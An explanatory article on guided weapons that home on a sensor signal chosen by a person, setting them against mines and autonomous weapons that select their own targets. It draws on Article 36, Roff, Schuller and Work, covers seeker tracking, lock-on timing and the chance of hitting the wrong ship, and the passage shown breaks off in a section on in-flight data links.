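# Weapons that attack a sensor signal selected by a person, and how they differ from weapons that select their own targets

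## What is a weapon with a human-selected signal?

A weapon with a human-selected signal is a guided weapon that attacks whatever produces a sensor signal picked by a person, such as a particular radar return, radio emission, heat source or patch of a video image. After the person picks the signal, the weapon's own sensors steer it to the target. The person decides what to attack, but the exact time and place of the strike depend on how the target moves and how the weapon follows it. These weapons complicate the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after activation with no further human intervention, because both kinds leave the exact time and place of the strike open.

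### One ship, three weapons

Suppose a navy wants to sink one particular warship as it crosses a strait.

Gunners who fire a shell at a ship aim at the point where they expect the ship to be when the shell lands. Nothing in the shell represents the ship, so if the ship turns while the shell is in flight, the shell still falls at that point, in empty water or on a ferry that has moved there.

An officer could instead fire a radar-guided missile. The officer's radar is a sensor, a device that turns a physical quantity in its surroundings into data. It detects radio energy returning from the ship, and this return is the signal. The radar's computer joins successive returns into a track, a series of detections that it treats as one moving object, and displays the track as a symbol. The officer judges that the symbol represents the warship, selects it and fires. The missile has its own sensor,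 the seeker, which detects the ship and supplies the data for steering. The seeker may use the missile's own radar, reflections of another radar's beam, or energy that the ship gives off. The missile turns when the ship turns, so nobody fixes the exact place or time of impact in advance, though the missile's range and flight time limit both. The area and period within which a weapon may apply force in this way are its envelope.

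Or the navy could have laid a mine in the strait weeks earlier. The mine stores a target profile, a pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target, such as a certain kind of engine noise. It explodes when its sensor detects a matching sound. It may explode under the warship, a sister ship, or a freighter with similar-sounding engines, and no person will have picked any of them. The mine's envelope is small in area, because the mine stays where the crew laid it, but may last for months, while the missile's covers a wide stretch of sea for a short time.

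The missile is like the shell in that a person singled out the ship, but like the mine in that sensor data determine where and when it explodes.

### "Where and when", or "what"

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons, proposed a way to sort such cases in the August 2019 discussion paper *Target profiles*. Moyes credits part of the idea to Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University. At an informal UN meeting of experts in April 2016, Roff had distinguished weapons that apply force at a "where and when" from weapons that apply force to a "what".

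In the "where and when" group, a commander judges that the target is at a certain place at a certain time and directs force there. Guns, artillery shells and aircraft bombs broadly work like this. The intelligence may be wrong, the gun may be inaccurate, and a computer may do the aiming, but a human authority has still determined that force should fall "there and then". Some of these weapons also carry a sensor that acts at the point of detonation. In an endnote, Moyes keeps them in this group because, once the weapon is in flight, its ballistic path makes the sensor input inevitable.

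Weapons that apply force to a "what" follow what Moyes calls the sensor-analysis-force process. Sensors produce data about their surroundings, and a machine, which may be as crude as a spring, analyses the data against a set of conditions. If the data meet the conditions, the weapon applies force at that time and place. In an anti-personnel landmine, the sensor is a pressure plate, the analysis is the compression of the spring, and the condition might be a weight greater than ten kilograms. The whole process runs within a limited area and period without human engagement. The conditions make up the target profile, and Moyes (2019), in *'Target profiles' as a basis for rules relating to autonomy in weapons*, calls such profiles a technical necessity for any system that independently identifies and strikes targets. Landmines, naval mines, missile-defence systems and certain guided missiles work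 this way.

A weapon with a human-selected signal attacks a specific object that an operator has identified, "or at least a specific sensor-representation of that object". In endnote 13, Article 36 acknowledges such weapons as "an additional category" alongside the main two. As with weapons that select their own targets, an analysis of sensor inputs determines when and where the strike happens, and there is typically an envelope, but here the analysis rests on some human assessment of those inputs. Certain guided missiles are of this kind, such as one for which a person selects certain radar signals to attack. Other guided missiles fit neither this description nor that of weapons that select their own targets.

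| Weapon | Place in Moyes's scheme | What a person specifies | What settles the exact time and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | "Where and when" | A point and a moment | The aim |
| Missile sent after a selected radar return | Additional category (endnote 13) | One signal, which the person takes to be one ship | The ship's movement and the seeker's data |
| Mine | "What" | A type of signal, and where the mine lies | The arrival of a ship that fits the profile |

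A weapon belongs to this category if a person specifies the object, or the signal that stands for it, and nobody fixes the exact time and place of the strike. The human choice distinguishes it from weapons with sensor-determined targeting, which strike whatever their sensors match to a stored description, and the open time and place distinguish it from artillery.

The word "some" in "some human assessment" matters because a person assesses only part of the data the weapon uses. The officer assessed a return on the ship's radar before launch. By the time the missile arrives, its seeker has collected a long run of new data that no person has looked at, and the missile steers by those data. The sensor-analysis-force process runs in this missile as it does in the mine, but from a starting point the officer supplied.

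Roff had come close to the same middle case a month before the UN meeting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on an expert meeting in Versoix, Switzerland, contains Roff's summary of a survey of more than 230 missiles and bombs from the five largest arms-exporting countries. Roff thought that "selection" was mostly too grand a word for what these weapons do with targets, and that "detection" might be better. A human has chosen the target if it is a specific location or an object marked by a laser. The weapon itself chooses only in limited cases, such as some anti-ship missiles, which pick from several ships they have identified, apparently by ranking them on preset criteria. Roff asked who chooses the target, which groups the laser-marked object with the fixed location. Moyes asked whether coordinates or sensor data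 tie the force to its target, so human-selected signals needed an endnote.

Article 36 mentions a weapon programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships. Although somebody has chosen those particular ships, Moyes treats even these signatures as target profiles, only very closely fitting ones. That classification seems right, because whoever loads a signature describes in advance what the ship will sound like, and nobody assesses the sound that sets the weapon off.

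Alan Schuller, a military lawyer at the US Naval War College, would draw the line elsewhere. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Schuller argues that if a machine precisely identifies and attacks a narrowly defined target that a human gave it, the human, not the machine, selected the target. Schuller's test is whether one can reasonably trace the machine's actions back to a human decision to attack "the target or class of target". The phrase "class of target" is broad, and perhaps covers even the mine in the strait if its profile is narrow enough. Schuller is concerned with whether a human has functionally made the decision to kill, and choosing a class may be enough for that. That does not show that choosing a class of ships is the same act as choosing a particular ship. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons is still debating the issue. Israel argued in September 2026 that where personnel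 have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement, while some delegations worried that excluding "fire-and-forget" systems would make the UN definition too narrow.

### The object and its signal

Moyes's parenthesis about a "sensor-representation" is the most important qualification in the endnote, because the officer with the radar display selects a symbol, not a ship. The symbol stands for a series of radio returns, and the officer infers that a warship is producing them. A merchant ship of similar size might produce much the same returns.

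Article 36's podcast of March 2021 discusses this gap, though in connection with target profiles. Moyes says in Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), *Article 36 Podcast episode 2*, that the profile "isn't the real thing"; it is a pattern of information in a form the weapon's sensors can use. Elizabeth Minor, an adviser to the group, adds that a machine does not see an object or a person. Designers start from a human concept such as "tank" and turn it into a pattern of data, perhaps the heat of an engine. The weapon then compares its sensor data with that pattern. Each step simplifies, so the pattern can also match things that nobody meant to attack. If the profile is the heat of vehicle engines in general, one of Article 36's examples, a civilian lorry fits it as well as an armoured carrier does, and the weapon can strike the lorry without malfunctioning.

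Like a target profile, a selected signal only stands in for the target. Designers write a profile in advance, and any number of things may fit it, whereas the return on the officer's display is a single occurrence, coming from one direction at one moment. The officer can pick it without an engineer having to define "warship" in a formula. This removes one source of error, since a freighter elsewhere in the strait does not become a target merely by resembling the warship.

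The missile can still hit the wrong ship in two ways. The officer may be wrong about what is producing the return, so the missile flies to the source of the selected signal, as it should, and hits a ferry. Or the officer may be right, but the seeker may switch during the flight from the warship's return to that of a nearby vessel, which nobody selected. A person selected the signal in both cases, but a person can be said to have chosen the ship that sinks only if the officer identified the return correctly and the seeker stayed on it until impact.

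### What Article 36 did with the category

Article 36 does not name the category again in its main later papers on the subject, though the boundaries set in most of those papers exclude these weapons.

Three months after *Target profiles*, Article 36 proposed in *Autonomy in weapons systems* (2019) to regulate every system in which sensor data trigger the use of force "without human evaluation of that data" and no person decides when and where the force falls. An officer who has studied a radar return and selected it has evaluated data, so the proposal implicitly excludes the missile. But the note justifies regulation by the uncertainty about where and when force will occur and about what will match the target profile in practice. The first uncertainty applies to the missile as much as to the mine, and the note does not explain why human evaluation of the signal justifies disregarding it.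 Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), published the same month, also concerns attacks in which planners do not set specific times and places and algorithms classify sensor data by pre-encoded profiles.

Minor (2020) made the exclusion clearer in *'Autonomous' weapons*, writing that users of systems that match sensor inputs to a profile will not know in advance the exact time, place "and object". *Target profiles* had stressed only the time and place. Because the description now includes the object, it no longer fits a weapon sent after one chosen ship, at least as long as the signal comes from that ship.

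The leaflet *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021), which Article 36 wrote and the coalition Stop Killer Robots circulates, is the exception. It draws the outer boundary around "all systems that apply force based on processing sensor inputs", meaning systems whose sensors determine where and when force will occur without a person setting this specifically. Read literally, that includes the missile with the selected return. Article 36 may not have intended this, since its missile example is Brimstone, an anti-tank weapon that it describes as released into an area to destroy objects with particular signatures, which is plainly a case of applying force to a "what".

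Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) again include the object in their description of autonomous weapons systems. They say the key feature of these systems is that the exact object, time and place are determined by sensor processing "rather than directly by a system's users". They also quote the ICRC's statement that the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". In February 2025, Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* accepted a UN draft that covered systems able to "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks, again without a separate category for human-selected signals.

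The group has also moved away from classifying weapons by their hardware. In March 2019, Article 36's *statement on human control to the UN discussions on autonomous weapons* cited anti-ship missiles among weapons with a built-in target profile. Five months later, Moyes's endnote put missiles steered to human-selected radar signals in a different category. These statements are consistent, since one missile may be usable in either way. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) illustrates this with an armed drone. The drone is part of an autonomous weapons system when a separate computer and sensor system gives it the target, but not when an operator directs it against a specific target.

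*Sensor-based targeting systems*, a later proposal by Anna Turek for Article 36, would go further and cover the selection of the signal. Turek suggests regulating the targeting system as a component in its own right, even where it only makes suggestions and a person decides whether to apply force. The officer's display might then come under the rules even though the missile does not, because a computer assembled the track before the officer chose it.

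## How is a missile given a radar signal, and how does it stay with it?

A computer builds the symbol from radar echoes before the officer in the strait selects it, and machines do most of what follows. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, uses the military term "detect-to-engage" for the whole sequence of actions that ends in an attack. How much a person can still change depends on the step and on how the missile is guided.

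### From the first echo to the impact

Suppose the officer's missile carries a radar of its own, but the warship is still too far away for that small radar to detect.

The navy's search radar first picks up echoes from the warship. The equipment automatically filters out echoes that are too weak or erratic to show, and the officer sees the rest as marks on a display. The officer can adjust the radar or wait for a better picture.

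The computer then forms the track. Machines have done this since the late 1950s, when the American air-defence network SAGE combined reports from radars around the edge of the continent into tracks. SAGE also highlighted the defences within range, Work adds, and its operators ordered the attack. The officer in the strait sees a symbol with a course and a speed, but does not see the computer assign a doubtful echo to one ship rather than its neighbour. The officer can ask for more evidence before trusting the symbol. The Nike Historical Society's *How It Worked* describes an electronic challenge that crews of the American Nike air-defence missile had for this purpose. Their equipment sent coded pulses to an unidentified object, and a friendly aircraft with the right equipment answered them. Silence was weaker evidence than an answer, because a friendly aircraft with a broken set would also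 have been silent.

Next the officer designates the track as the target. Until the missile launches, the officer can still choose another symbol or none. The computer works out whether the missile can reach the ship and where the two should meet, then loads the data for the flight into the missile. In AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, these data pass through what Air Combat Command's *AIM-120 AMRAAM* (2022) calls an umbilical connection to the launch platform. The data specify where an object should be and how it is moving, but not why the officer believes it is a warship.

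The officer then fires the missile. A booster brings it up to speed, and in some missiles the steering surfaces stay locked while the booster burns, according to *Chapter 15 Guidance and Control*, part of a naval weapons textbook on the Federation of American Scientists website. After launch, the officer can influence the attack only through the missile's radio link, if it has one.

The middle of the flight is often the longest part. The missile measures its own accelerations, uses them to calculate its position (inertial navigation) and heads for the point where the ship should be. The navy's radar keeps tracking the ship, and the computer sends corrections over the data link when the ship turns. The officer can watch this and perhaps redirect the missile. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace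 Research Institute, separates munitions that a crew can retarget in flight from "fire-and-forget" weapons, which the crew cannot retarget. But the computer takes the corrections directly from the track, without the officer's input, so if it has attached the track to a different ship during the flight, the corrections lead the missile to that ship.

When the missile nears the target's predicted position, it switches on its seeker, which searches the area around that position and locks onto a radar return. With most missiles of this type, the officer sees none of the seeker's data and so cannot compare this return with the one on the ship's display.

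In the last phase, the missile homes in on the ship. This phase starts anywhere from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact, according to *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010), an overview of homing missiles in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The missile corrects the errors left over from the earlier phases and detonates at or near the ship. The officer can watch the two symbols merge but can no longer change the outcome unless the link still carries orders.

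### How a seeker holds on to one return

A radar seeker can measure up to three things about a return: its direction, the distance to its source, and the closing speed, which is the rate at which that distance shrinks. Palumbo explains that a seeker that uses the missile's own radar can measure all three, while one that relies on another radar's beam can measure direction and sometimes closing speed. A passive seeker, which only receives energy from the target, can readily measure only direction.

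These measurements are noisy, so a program in the missile, called the guidance filter, combines them into a running estimate of the target's position and motion. The missile can use that estimate to predict the next return. Suppose a return came from ten kilometres dead ahead and the gap is closing at 300 metres a second. One second later, the same object should produce a return from about 9.7 kilometres and almost the same direction. The seeker treats a return that fits this prediction as the next in the series and disregards one from a ferry two kilometres nearer. Closing speed helps distinguish objects at nearly the same distance and direction, because the missile closes on a ship steaming away from it a little more slowly than on the cliff behind the ship.

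A seeker follows a signal by predicting its next position, much as someone at a high window can follow one umbrella through a crowd without learning who is carrying it. If two umbrellas cross, the watcher may end up following the wrong one. A seeker can switch to the wrong ship in the same way when two ships pass close together, and some of the accidents with these weapons began with this sort of confusion.

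Steering requires no more knowledge of the target than tracking does. Under proportional navigation, which Palumbo describes as one of the oldest and most frequently used guidance rules, the missile turns in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing. The geometry is the same as in a collision at sea, where two vessels will hit each other if the bearing between them stays constant as they get nearer. The missile keeps turning to cancel changes in bearing until it hits, whether the target is a destroyer or a car ferry.

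A seeker of this basic type can therefore establish that two successive returns probably came from the same object, but it cannot identify the object, so it cannot correct an officer who has misjudged what the object is.

### Homing weapons from the 1940s onwards

Designers first tried to have a person steer the weapon. Project Dryden, an American glide bomb begun in January 1941, was to carry a television camera so that a distant operator could watch the picture and guide the bomb to its target. Flight tests showed that the television guidance was not yet good enough, and the programme turned to radar in 1942, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. The result was Pelican, a glide bomb that homed on the reflections of another radar's beam.

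The Fido torpedo reached combat sooner, in May 1943, when American aircraft began dropping it against German submarines. It had underwater microphones around its middle and steered towards the noise of the submarine. Work lists it among weapons that home on targets selected by human operators. That is fair as a description of the crew's intention to hit a submarine they had selected, but the torpedo itself followed a noise.

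The US Navy's Bat, a glide bomb with its own radar, followed in 1945. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *23 Apr 1945* dates its first combat use to that day, when a patrol squadron launched two at shipping in Balikpapan harbour, Borneo. According to the Navy's account in the Otago Daily Times' *Controlled by Radar* (1945), the crew sighted a ship, headed the weapon towards it and touched a button, and the Bat flew to that ship even if it was in a convoy that changed course. The crew thus chose the signal that the weapon followed.

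The Bat did less well in practice. NIST, the US standards institute, which built the weapon, credits it with "deadly precision" on a page about its museum piece. *Bureau of Standards SWOD MK 9/ASM-N-2 Bat* (Parsch, 2003) is more critical and more detailed. It reports that the Bat severely damaged some ships, but that its success rate was mediocre at best and that near land it tended to home on docks and mountains. Post-war tests against an old battleship were also disappointing, and the Navy retired the weapon in the early 1950s. Although a crew had looked at a ship and chosen it, the Bat's radar could not distinguish the ship from a large reflector beside it, such as a dock.

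The later history of radar homing is partly a search for a sharper and more selective signal. The RAF Museum's *Raytheon AIM7 Sparrow* describes how the American Sparrow air-to-air missile went through three guidance methods in about a decade. Sparrow I flew along the fighter's radar beam. Sparrow II had a complete radar of its own, but the US Navy dropped it in 1956 in favour of Sparrow III, which homed on reflections of the fighter's beam and entered service in 1958. Other missiles still carried their own radar. The US Air Force bought BOMARC, an active-homing missile for defence against bombers, and from 1974 the Navy's Phoenix used reflections from another radar for much of its flight and its own radar at the end. AMRAAM, which the Air Force declared operational in 1991, needed far less help from the aircraft's radar.

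### Four ways to tie a missile to a target

Designers can put the sensor, the transmitter and the computer in the missile or leave them with the launcher. This choice determines what represents the target inside the missile and how long the crew takes part in the attack.

| Arrangement | Example | What stands for the target in the missile | How long a person stays involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command guidance | Nike | Nothing; the missile receives steering orders | The crew's own equipment steers the missile until it explodes |
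| Semi-active homing | Sparrow III | A reflection of the launch aircraft's radar beam | The crew must keep its radar on the target until impact |
| Active homing with mid-course updates | AMRAAM | An expected position and motion, then a reflection of the missile's own radar | At long range, until the missile's radar takes over |
| Passive homing on a radar's emissions | HARM | The direction and characteristics of an emission | Usually until launch |

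**Command guidance.** In August 1944 a US Army lieutenant, Jacob Schaefer, proposed a rocket that two radars and a computer would guide from the ground. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the idea into Nike and urged the Army to keep the costly, complicated equipment on the ground, where crews could maintain and reuse it. The first site opened in December 1953, according to the history of the system published by FAS (1996). The National Park Service's *Nike Missiles* explains that one radar found aircraft, another followed the selected aircraft and a third followed the missile. A crew member gave the order to fire. The computer then compared the positions of the aircraft and the missile, kept recalculating where they would meet and radioed steering orders to the missile.

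The Nike missile had no sensor that could detect the target, so the ground computer also had to order the explosion, according to *Nike Computer*, a technical account of the system. A person would have been too slow, because at the missile's speed an error of a tenth of a second put the burst about 300 feet from the right place. The crew had the means to interfere until the end, since every order came from equipment in its charge, but it could not have done the computer's work. The crew could act more usefully earlier in the engagement, when it had more time. With the long-range radar of the improved Nike Hercules, a later model that became operational in 1961, more than 400 seconds could pass between detecting an aircraft and intercepting it, by FAS's figures.

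**Semi-active homing.** Sparrow III carries a receiver but no transmitter. The launch aircraft holds its radar on the selected aircraft, and the missile steers towards the reflections. The missile therefore follows whatever the beam is illuminating. Palumbo calls the illuminating source "largely responsible for target selection". If the crew moves the beam elsewhere, the missile loses the reflection they chose for it. Of the four homing arrangements, this one depends most on the person's continuing choice. Even if the crew holds the beam on the target, a target of awkward shape may reflect little energy towards the missile, because the beam comes from one place and the missile receives the reflection in another. In extreme cases, according to FAS's textbook chapter, the missile loses the target altogether.

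In a variant called track-via-missile, the missile's seeker measures the direction of the reflection and sends its measurements back to the launcher. A computer on the ground then calculates the steering orders, and may also use tracking from its own radar. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system works roughly like this. Unlike the officer in the strait, the launching side gets a second view of the target from close by, although a computer, not a person, makes immediate use of it.

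**Active homing with mid-course updates.** AMRAAM is first given an expected target position and later homes on the target's radar return. Before launch, the aircraft's computer programs the missile to reach an area near the target, which the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* calls a "homing basket". During a long flight, the aircraft sends updated target information, and the missile switches to its own radar once the target is in range, according to *AMRAAM* by NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation procurement command. The pilot can then turn away, and can have several missiles in the air at several targets. How long the pilot stays involved depends on distance as well as design. At short range, AMRAAM can use its own radar without help from the aircraft, which frees the pilot for other targets immediately.

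NAVAIR also mentions a "home-on-jam" mode, in which the missile steers towards a transmitter that is interfering with its radar. The missile then follows the transmitter's emission instead of the reflection the pilot selected. If the selected aircraft is doing the jamming, the target is still the same, but if another aircraft is doing it, the missile may be heading for something the pilot never picked.

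**Passive homing on a radar's emissions.** HARM is an American missile for attacking air-defence radars. Air Combat Command's *AGM-88 HARM* (2022) describes an antenna in the missile's nose that receives radio energy over a broad band, allowing it to home on enemy radar emissions. The missile doesn't need to transmit, so no seeker beam warns the target, but it depends on the enemy radar continuing to transmit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-88 HARM* reports that some newer versions have better satellite and inertial guidance, and that the AGM-88E adds a radar seeker for the final approach. These changes reduce the missile's dependence on emissions by letting it also use the target's location or radar reflection.

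An emission carries more information than an echo. Its frequency and pulse timing may reveal what type of radar is transmitting, which helps to make up for a passive seeker's inability to measure distance and closing speed. But several radars of the same type may share those characteristics, so HARM is close to the line between weapons that attack a human-selected signal and weapons that attack whatever fits a target profile. A person has selected the signal if the crew picks out one transmitting radar and fires at it, but not if the crew launches the missile to attack any emission that fits a stored description. The U.S. Air Force, in *AGM-88 HARM*, states that the missile can detect, attack and destroy a target "with minimum aircrew input", which is compatible with either use.

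### Lock-on before and after launch

A missile locks on when its seeker starts to follow one particular return. With lock-on before launch, this happens while the missile is still on its launcher. Palumbo describes short-range missiles whose seekers must acquire the target before launch and which start homing as soon as they are launched. The crew can check that the seeker points at the object they chose, either by comparing it with their own radar or by looking, and can hold fire if it does not. Once fired, the missile follows the return they checked until impact, unless the seeker loses it.

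With lock-on after launch, the launcher's radar follows one series of returns, and the missile's seeker later starts a second series from a different angle and with a different sensor. The only link between the two is the prediction that the object the seeker finds near the expected position is the one the person selected. In a 2003 test by the Israeli company Rafael, a Python-5 missile used position data from the aircraft's radar to fly toward a target about fifteen nautical miles away, and its seeker began to scan only when the missile was about five miles from the target. If another aircraft had been near the predicted position, the seeker could have locked on to it even if every part of the missile was working correctly.

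Armed forces accept this weaker link because it lets them fire from farther away. A missile is small, so its transmitter is weak and its seeker picks up targets only at short range. A seeker also cannot lock on from inside a closed weapons bay, where stealth aircraft carry their missiles. Updates during the flight partly strengthen the link by keeping the prediction current, and some weapons send back video so that an operator can confirm the lock. Without either, the seeker has to search a larger area the longer the missile flies.

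According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, people assign the targets of almost all guided munitions, and the weapon's autonomy serves only to locate the target, follow it and strike it. They add that in missile terminology, "autonomous" means that the missile finds its assigned target by itself. Their argument is convincing for missiles that lock on before launch, but finding is harder to separate from selecting when a missile locks on after launch. The missile receives the officer's designation as a position and a speed. If its seeker detects two ships near the predicted point, it will follow one of them, even though both may fit the designation.

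Work's description of weapons fired beyond the line of sight supports the doubt. Work writes that such a weapon detects targets with its sensors, then classifies and selects a particular one in its field of view and completes the attack "all on its own". Work still counts the human as having selected the target, because a human chose it, or the specific group it belongs to, before activating the weapon. The officer and the seeker select the same ship when the warship is alone on the water, but in a busy strait the seeker may select the ferry next to the warship the officer chose.

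## How far do the time and place of the strike stay open?

The strike can happen anywhere the target can go before the missile reaches it. If the target is a ship and the flight is short, this is a small area of sea. The area grows with the target's speed and the length of the flight, up to the limit of the missile's range. Its size matters most with lock-on after launch, because a larger search area is more likely to contain another ship.

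### Range and acquisition area

*Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, a 1992 history by Hatch, Luber and Walker, describes the American Harpoon anti-ship missile as a "launch and leave" weapon, which needs no help after launch. Like the officer's missile, the Harpoon turns on its radar seeker only near the target. The area in which the seeker could then pick up an object is its acquisition area, or "acquisition basket" in United States policy.

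The area in which the seeker is switched on can be far smaller than the area the missile can reach. The Chinese C-802 anti-ship missile has a range of 120 km, so it could reach an area of about 45,000 square kilometres from one launch point. A ferry near the start of the missile's flight path is well within range, but a seeker that is switched off cannot lock on to it. Article 36 makes the same distinction for weapons with target profiles. The important limits are the space and time in which the sensor process runs, which may be much narrower than the vehicle's range and endurance.

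A weapon with a small acquisition area tends to miss if its information about the target's position is out of date. In *Houthi maritime strike capabilities*, Cranny-Evans quotes the naval specialist Sidharth Kaushal on the missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement fires at shipping. Kaushal says a surveillance ship can supply only a target's distance and bearing, so the Houthis would rely on the width of the seeker's sweep to find the target. Camera-like seekers typically have a narrower view than radar seekers and need a more accurate starting position. An anti-ship ballistic missile has only a short time to search, and it finds nothing if the ship has moved out of view. A wider view makes the missile more likely to hit a ship, but it may be the wrong one.

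Some missiles can widen the search themselves. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, describes a Harpoon version that could fly a cloverleaf pattern if it did not detect its first target. That version was cancelled because the Cold War ended, but the US Navy put its guidance into older missiles. An officer who fires such a missile has selected one ship, but the missile may then search water the officer never examined.

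### A ship at 30 knots

Suppose the officer's radar measures the warship's position exactly and then loses contact, and the missile's seeker switches on ten minutes later. At 30 knots the warship can travel 9.3 km in that time, so it is somewhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres. If other ships are spread at random, with an average of one per 500 square kilometres, the circle contains an average of 270 ÷ 500, or about 0.54, of them. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, gives a 58% chance (e^−0.54) that the circle contains no other ship, and so about a 42% chance that it contains at least one.

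If the missile receives a new position 30 seconds before its seeker switches on, the warship can have moved only about 460 metres. The circle shrinks to about 0.7 square kilometres, and the chance that another ship is in it falls to about 0.1%. The circle's area grows with the square of the delay, so a delay one-twentieth as long makes the circle 400 times smaller.

| Age of the position at switch-on | Area where the warship could be | Chance of another ship there, at one per 500 sq km | Same, at one per 50 sq km |
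|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 270 sq km | 42% | over 99% |
| 2 minutes | 11 sq km | 2% | 19% |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 sq km | 0.1% | 1.3% |

These figures are the chances that another ship is present, and the chance of hitting it is lower. At the lower density, the seeker would pick the wrong ship about 23% of the time if it were equally likely to pick any ship in the ten-minute circle.

The calculation assumes that the seeker searches exactly the circle and cannot tell one ship from another. It also assumes that the warship can go in any direction at full speed. This exaggerates the area, since a coastline may block some directions and most ships hold a course for a while, but errors in real radar positions would increase it. The late update also helps much less if the seeker accepts any return within several kilometres instead of ignoring everything outside a very small circle.

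The least realistic assumption is that ships are spread at random. In a strait, ships crowd into lanes and often travel the same way. The last column of the table shows the effect of ten times as much traffic, but it still treats the ships as independent of one another. A ferry 300 metres from the warship is inside the 30-second circle whatever the average density of traffic in the area.

The US National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) analyses a fuller version of this problem for moving targets on the earth's surface, such as tanks and patrol boats. The target manoeuvres to avoid attack among randomly placed "false contacts", which are real objects that a sensor could confuse with it. The search starts at the target's predicted position and expands outwards. It succeeds if the target is within the sensor's reach and the sensor does not mistake a false contact for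 it first.

The density of false contacts affected the result more than anything else. In one comparison, a weapon with a simple seeker that could not recognise the target needed position reports two and a half times as often as an aircraft whose sensors and crew could reject four out of five false contacts. Giving the seeker a slight ability to recognise the target made essentially no difference. The committee also found that a steady stream of reports works better than a single one, because it reveals the target's speed and heading. The computer can then narrow the target's likely location to a patch ahead of its last position, instead of a full circle around it.

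The committee thought the problem was fairly easy to manage when false contacts were at least 3,000 feet apart on average. It noted that they might be only 150 feet apart in a military convoy, so the weapon would need much more accurate tracking or an effective way to recognise its target.

How far the firer's choice determines what a given missile hits therefore depends on how crowded the area is, how much time has passed since the target was located, and whether the missile receives updates. An officer who fires at a ten-minute-old position in a crowded shipping lane has chosen little more than an area and a kind of object.

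An anti-ship version of the American Tomahawk missile shows how much the quality of the target's position data matters. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes that US Navy ships had no good way to tell this missile where to look for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. He argues that if they had, it would have been a homing missile and not "a wide-area search-and-destroy missile". Hatch and colleagues, however, report that the Outlaw Shark exercises, with simulated launches in the Mediterranean, showed that the Navy could combine ship positions from many sources to target a missile hundreds of miles away. Scharre relies on anecdotes from officers, while Hatch and colleagues describe their own laboratory's work. Both accounts may be right, since a method that works in an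 exercise with a specialist team may still be hard for an ordinary crew to use.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

Short-range air-to-air missiles that lock on before launch have the shortest flights, tens of seconds at most if Palumbo's figures for the homing phase are a guide. Even in 20 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers five kilometres, a distance that would take the warship more than five minutes, and it can also climb or dive. The place of the strike is therefore quite open, although the strike is still closely tied to the pilot's choice.

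Anti-ship missiles usually take minutes to reach their targets. CSIS, another Washington think tank, lists the Harpoon with a range of 90 to 240 km and a speed of about 292 metres a second, so a straight flight at full range would take roughly 5 to 14 minutes. Cranny-Evans's figures for the C-802 imply just under seven minutes. The ten-minute delay in the example is realistic for a long-range shot without updates. The Harpoon entered service in 1977 and is still being adapted. In *Harpoon Coastal Defense System successfully intercepts target vessel in crucial testing*, Cosgrove (2026) reported in August that a version for coastal defence had completed its first developmental test.

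The place of a strike can be fixed at launch even when the flight is long. Hatch and colleagues mention flights of two to four hours for the land-attack Tomahawk, but a target such as a power station does not move in that time.

Missiles that attack radars face a different difficulty because the radar may stop transmitting. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* reports that the HARM missile takes about four and a half minutes from launch to detonation, over about 55 miles. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* explains that HARM's developers wanted a fast missile partly because speed left enemy operators less time to switch off. Naval Gazing's *Anti Radiation Missiles* describes the opposite approach in the British ALARM missile, which can hang from a parachute for several minutes if the radar goes silent. If the radar transmits again, ALARM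 fires a second rocket motor and attacks. Otherwise, it destroys itself.

While ALARM hangs there, no radar is transmitting the signal that the crew selected. The next suitable signal will probably come from the same radar, but a neighbouring radar of the same type might start transmitting first, and this becomes more likely the longer the missile waits. A radar-homing missile that locks on after launch, like the one in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, has a gap between the person's choice of a signal and the missile's detection of it, even without a wait.

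By comparison, the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radars by itself, can fly for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles, according to Brookings. Its flight time is over 30 times as long as HARM's. In a UN statement that CNAS (2015) published, Scharre used this sort of difference to distinguish homing missiles from autonomous weapons. Scharre said that homing missiles generally have a narrow field of view and little ability to loiter, and that people launch them at specific targets. This is true of most of these weapons, but field of view and loitering time are matters of degree, and ALARM's parachute and the Harpoon's cloverleaf search already extend them.

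### Updates, redirection and abort

A data link can reduce how far the time and place of the strike stay open after launch. *Net Enabled Weapons (NEW) Support to ASuW* (Kelly, 2012), a set of US Navy slides on attacking ships, lists three uses for such a link: updating the target's position, giving the missile a different target and aborting the attack.

NAVAIR reports that in a test of the Harpoon Block II+, an F/A-18 fighter sent the missile new target locations during the missile's flight, before its own radar acquired a moving ship. The first delivery, in 2018, was only 15 missiles, according to Seapower's *Boeing to Deliver Second Batch of Net-Enabled Harpoons to Navy in 2020*.

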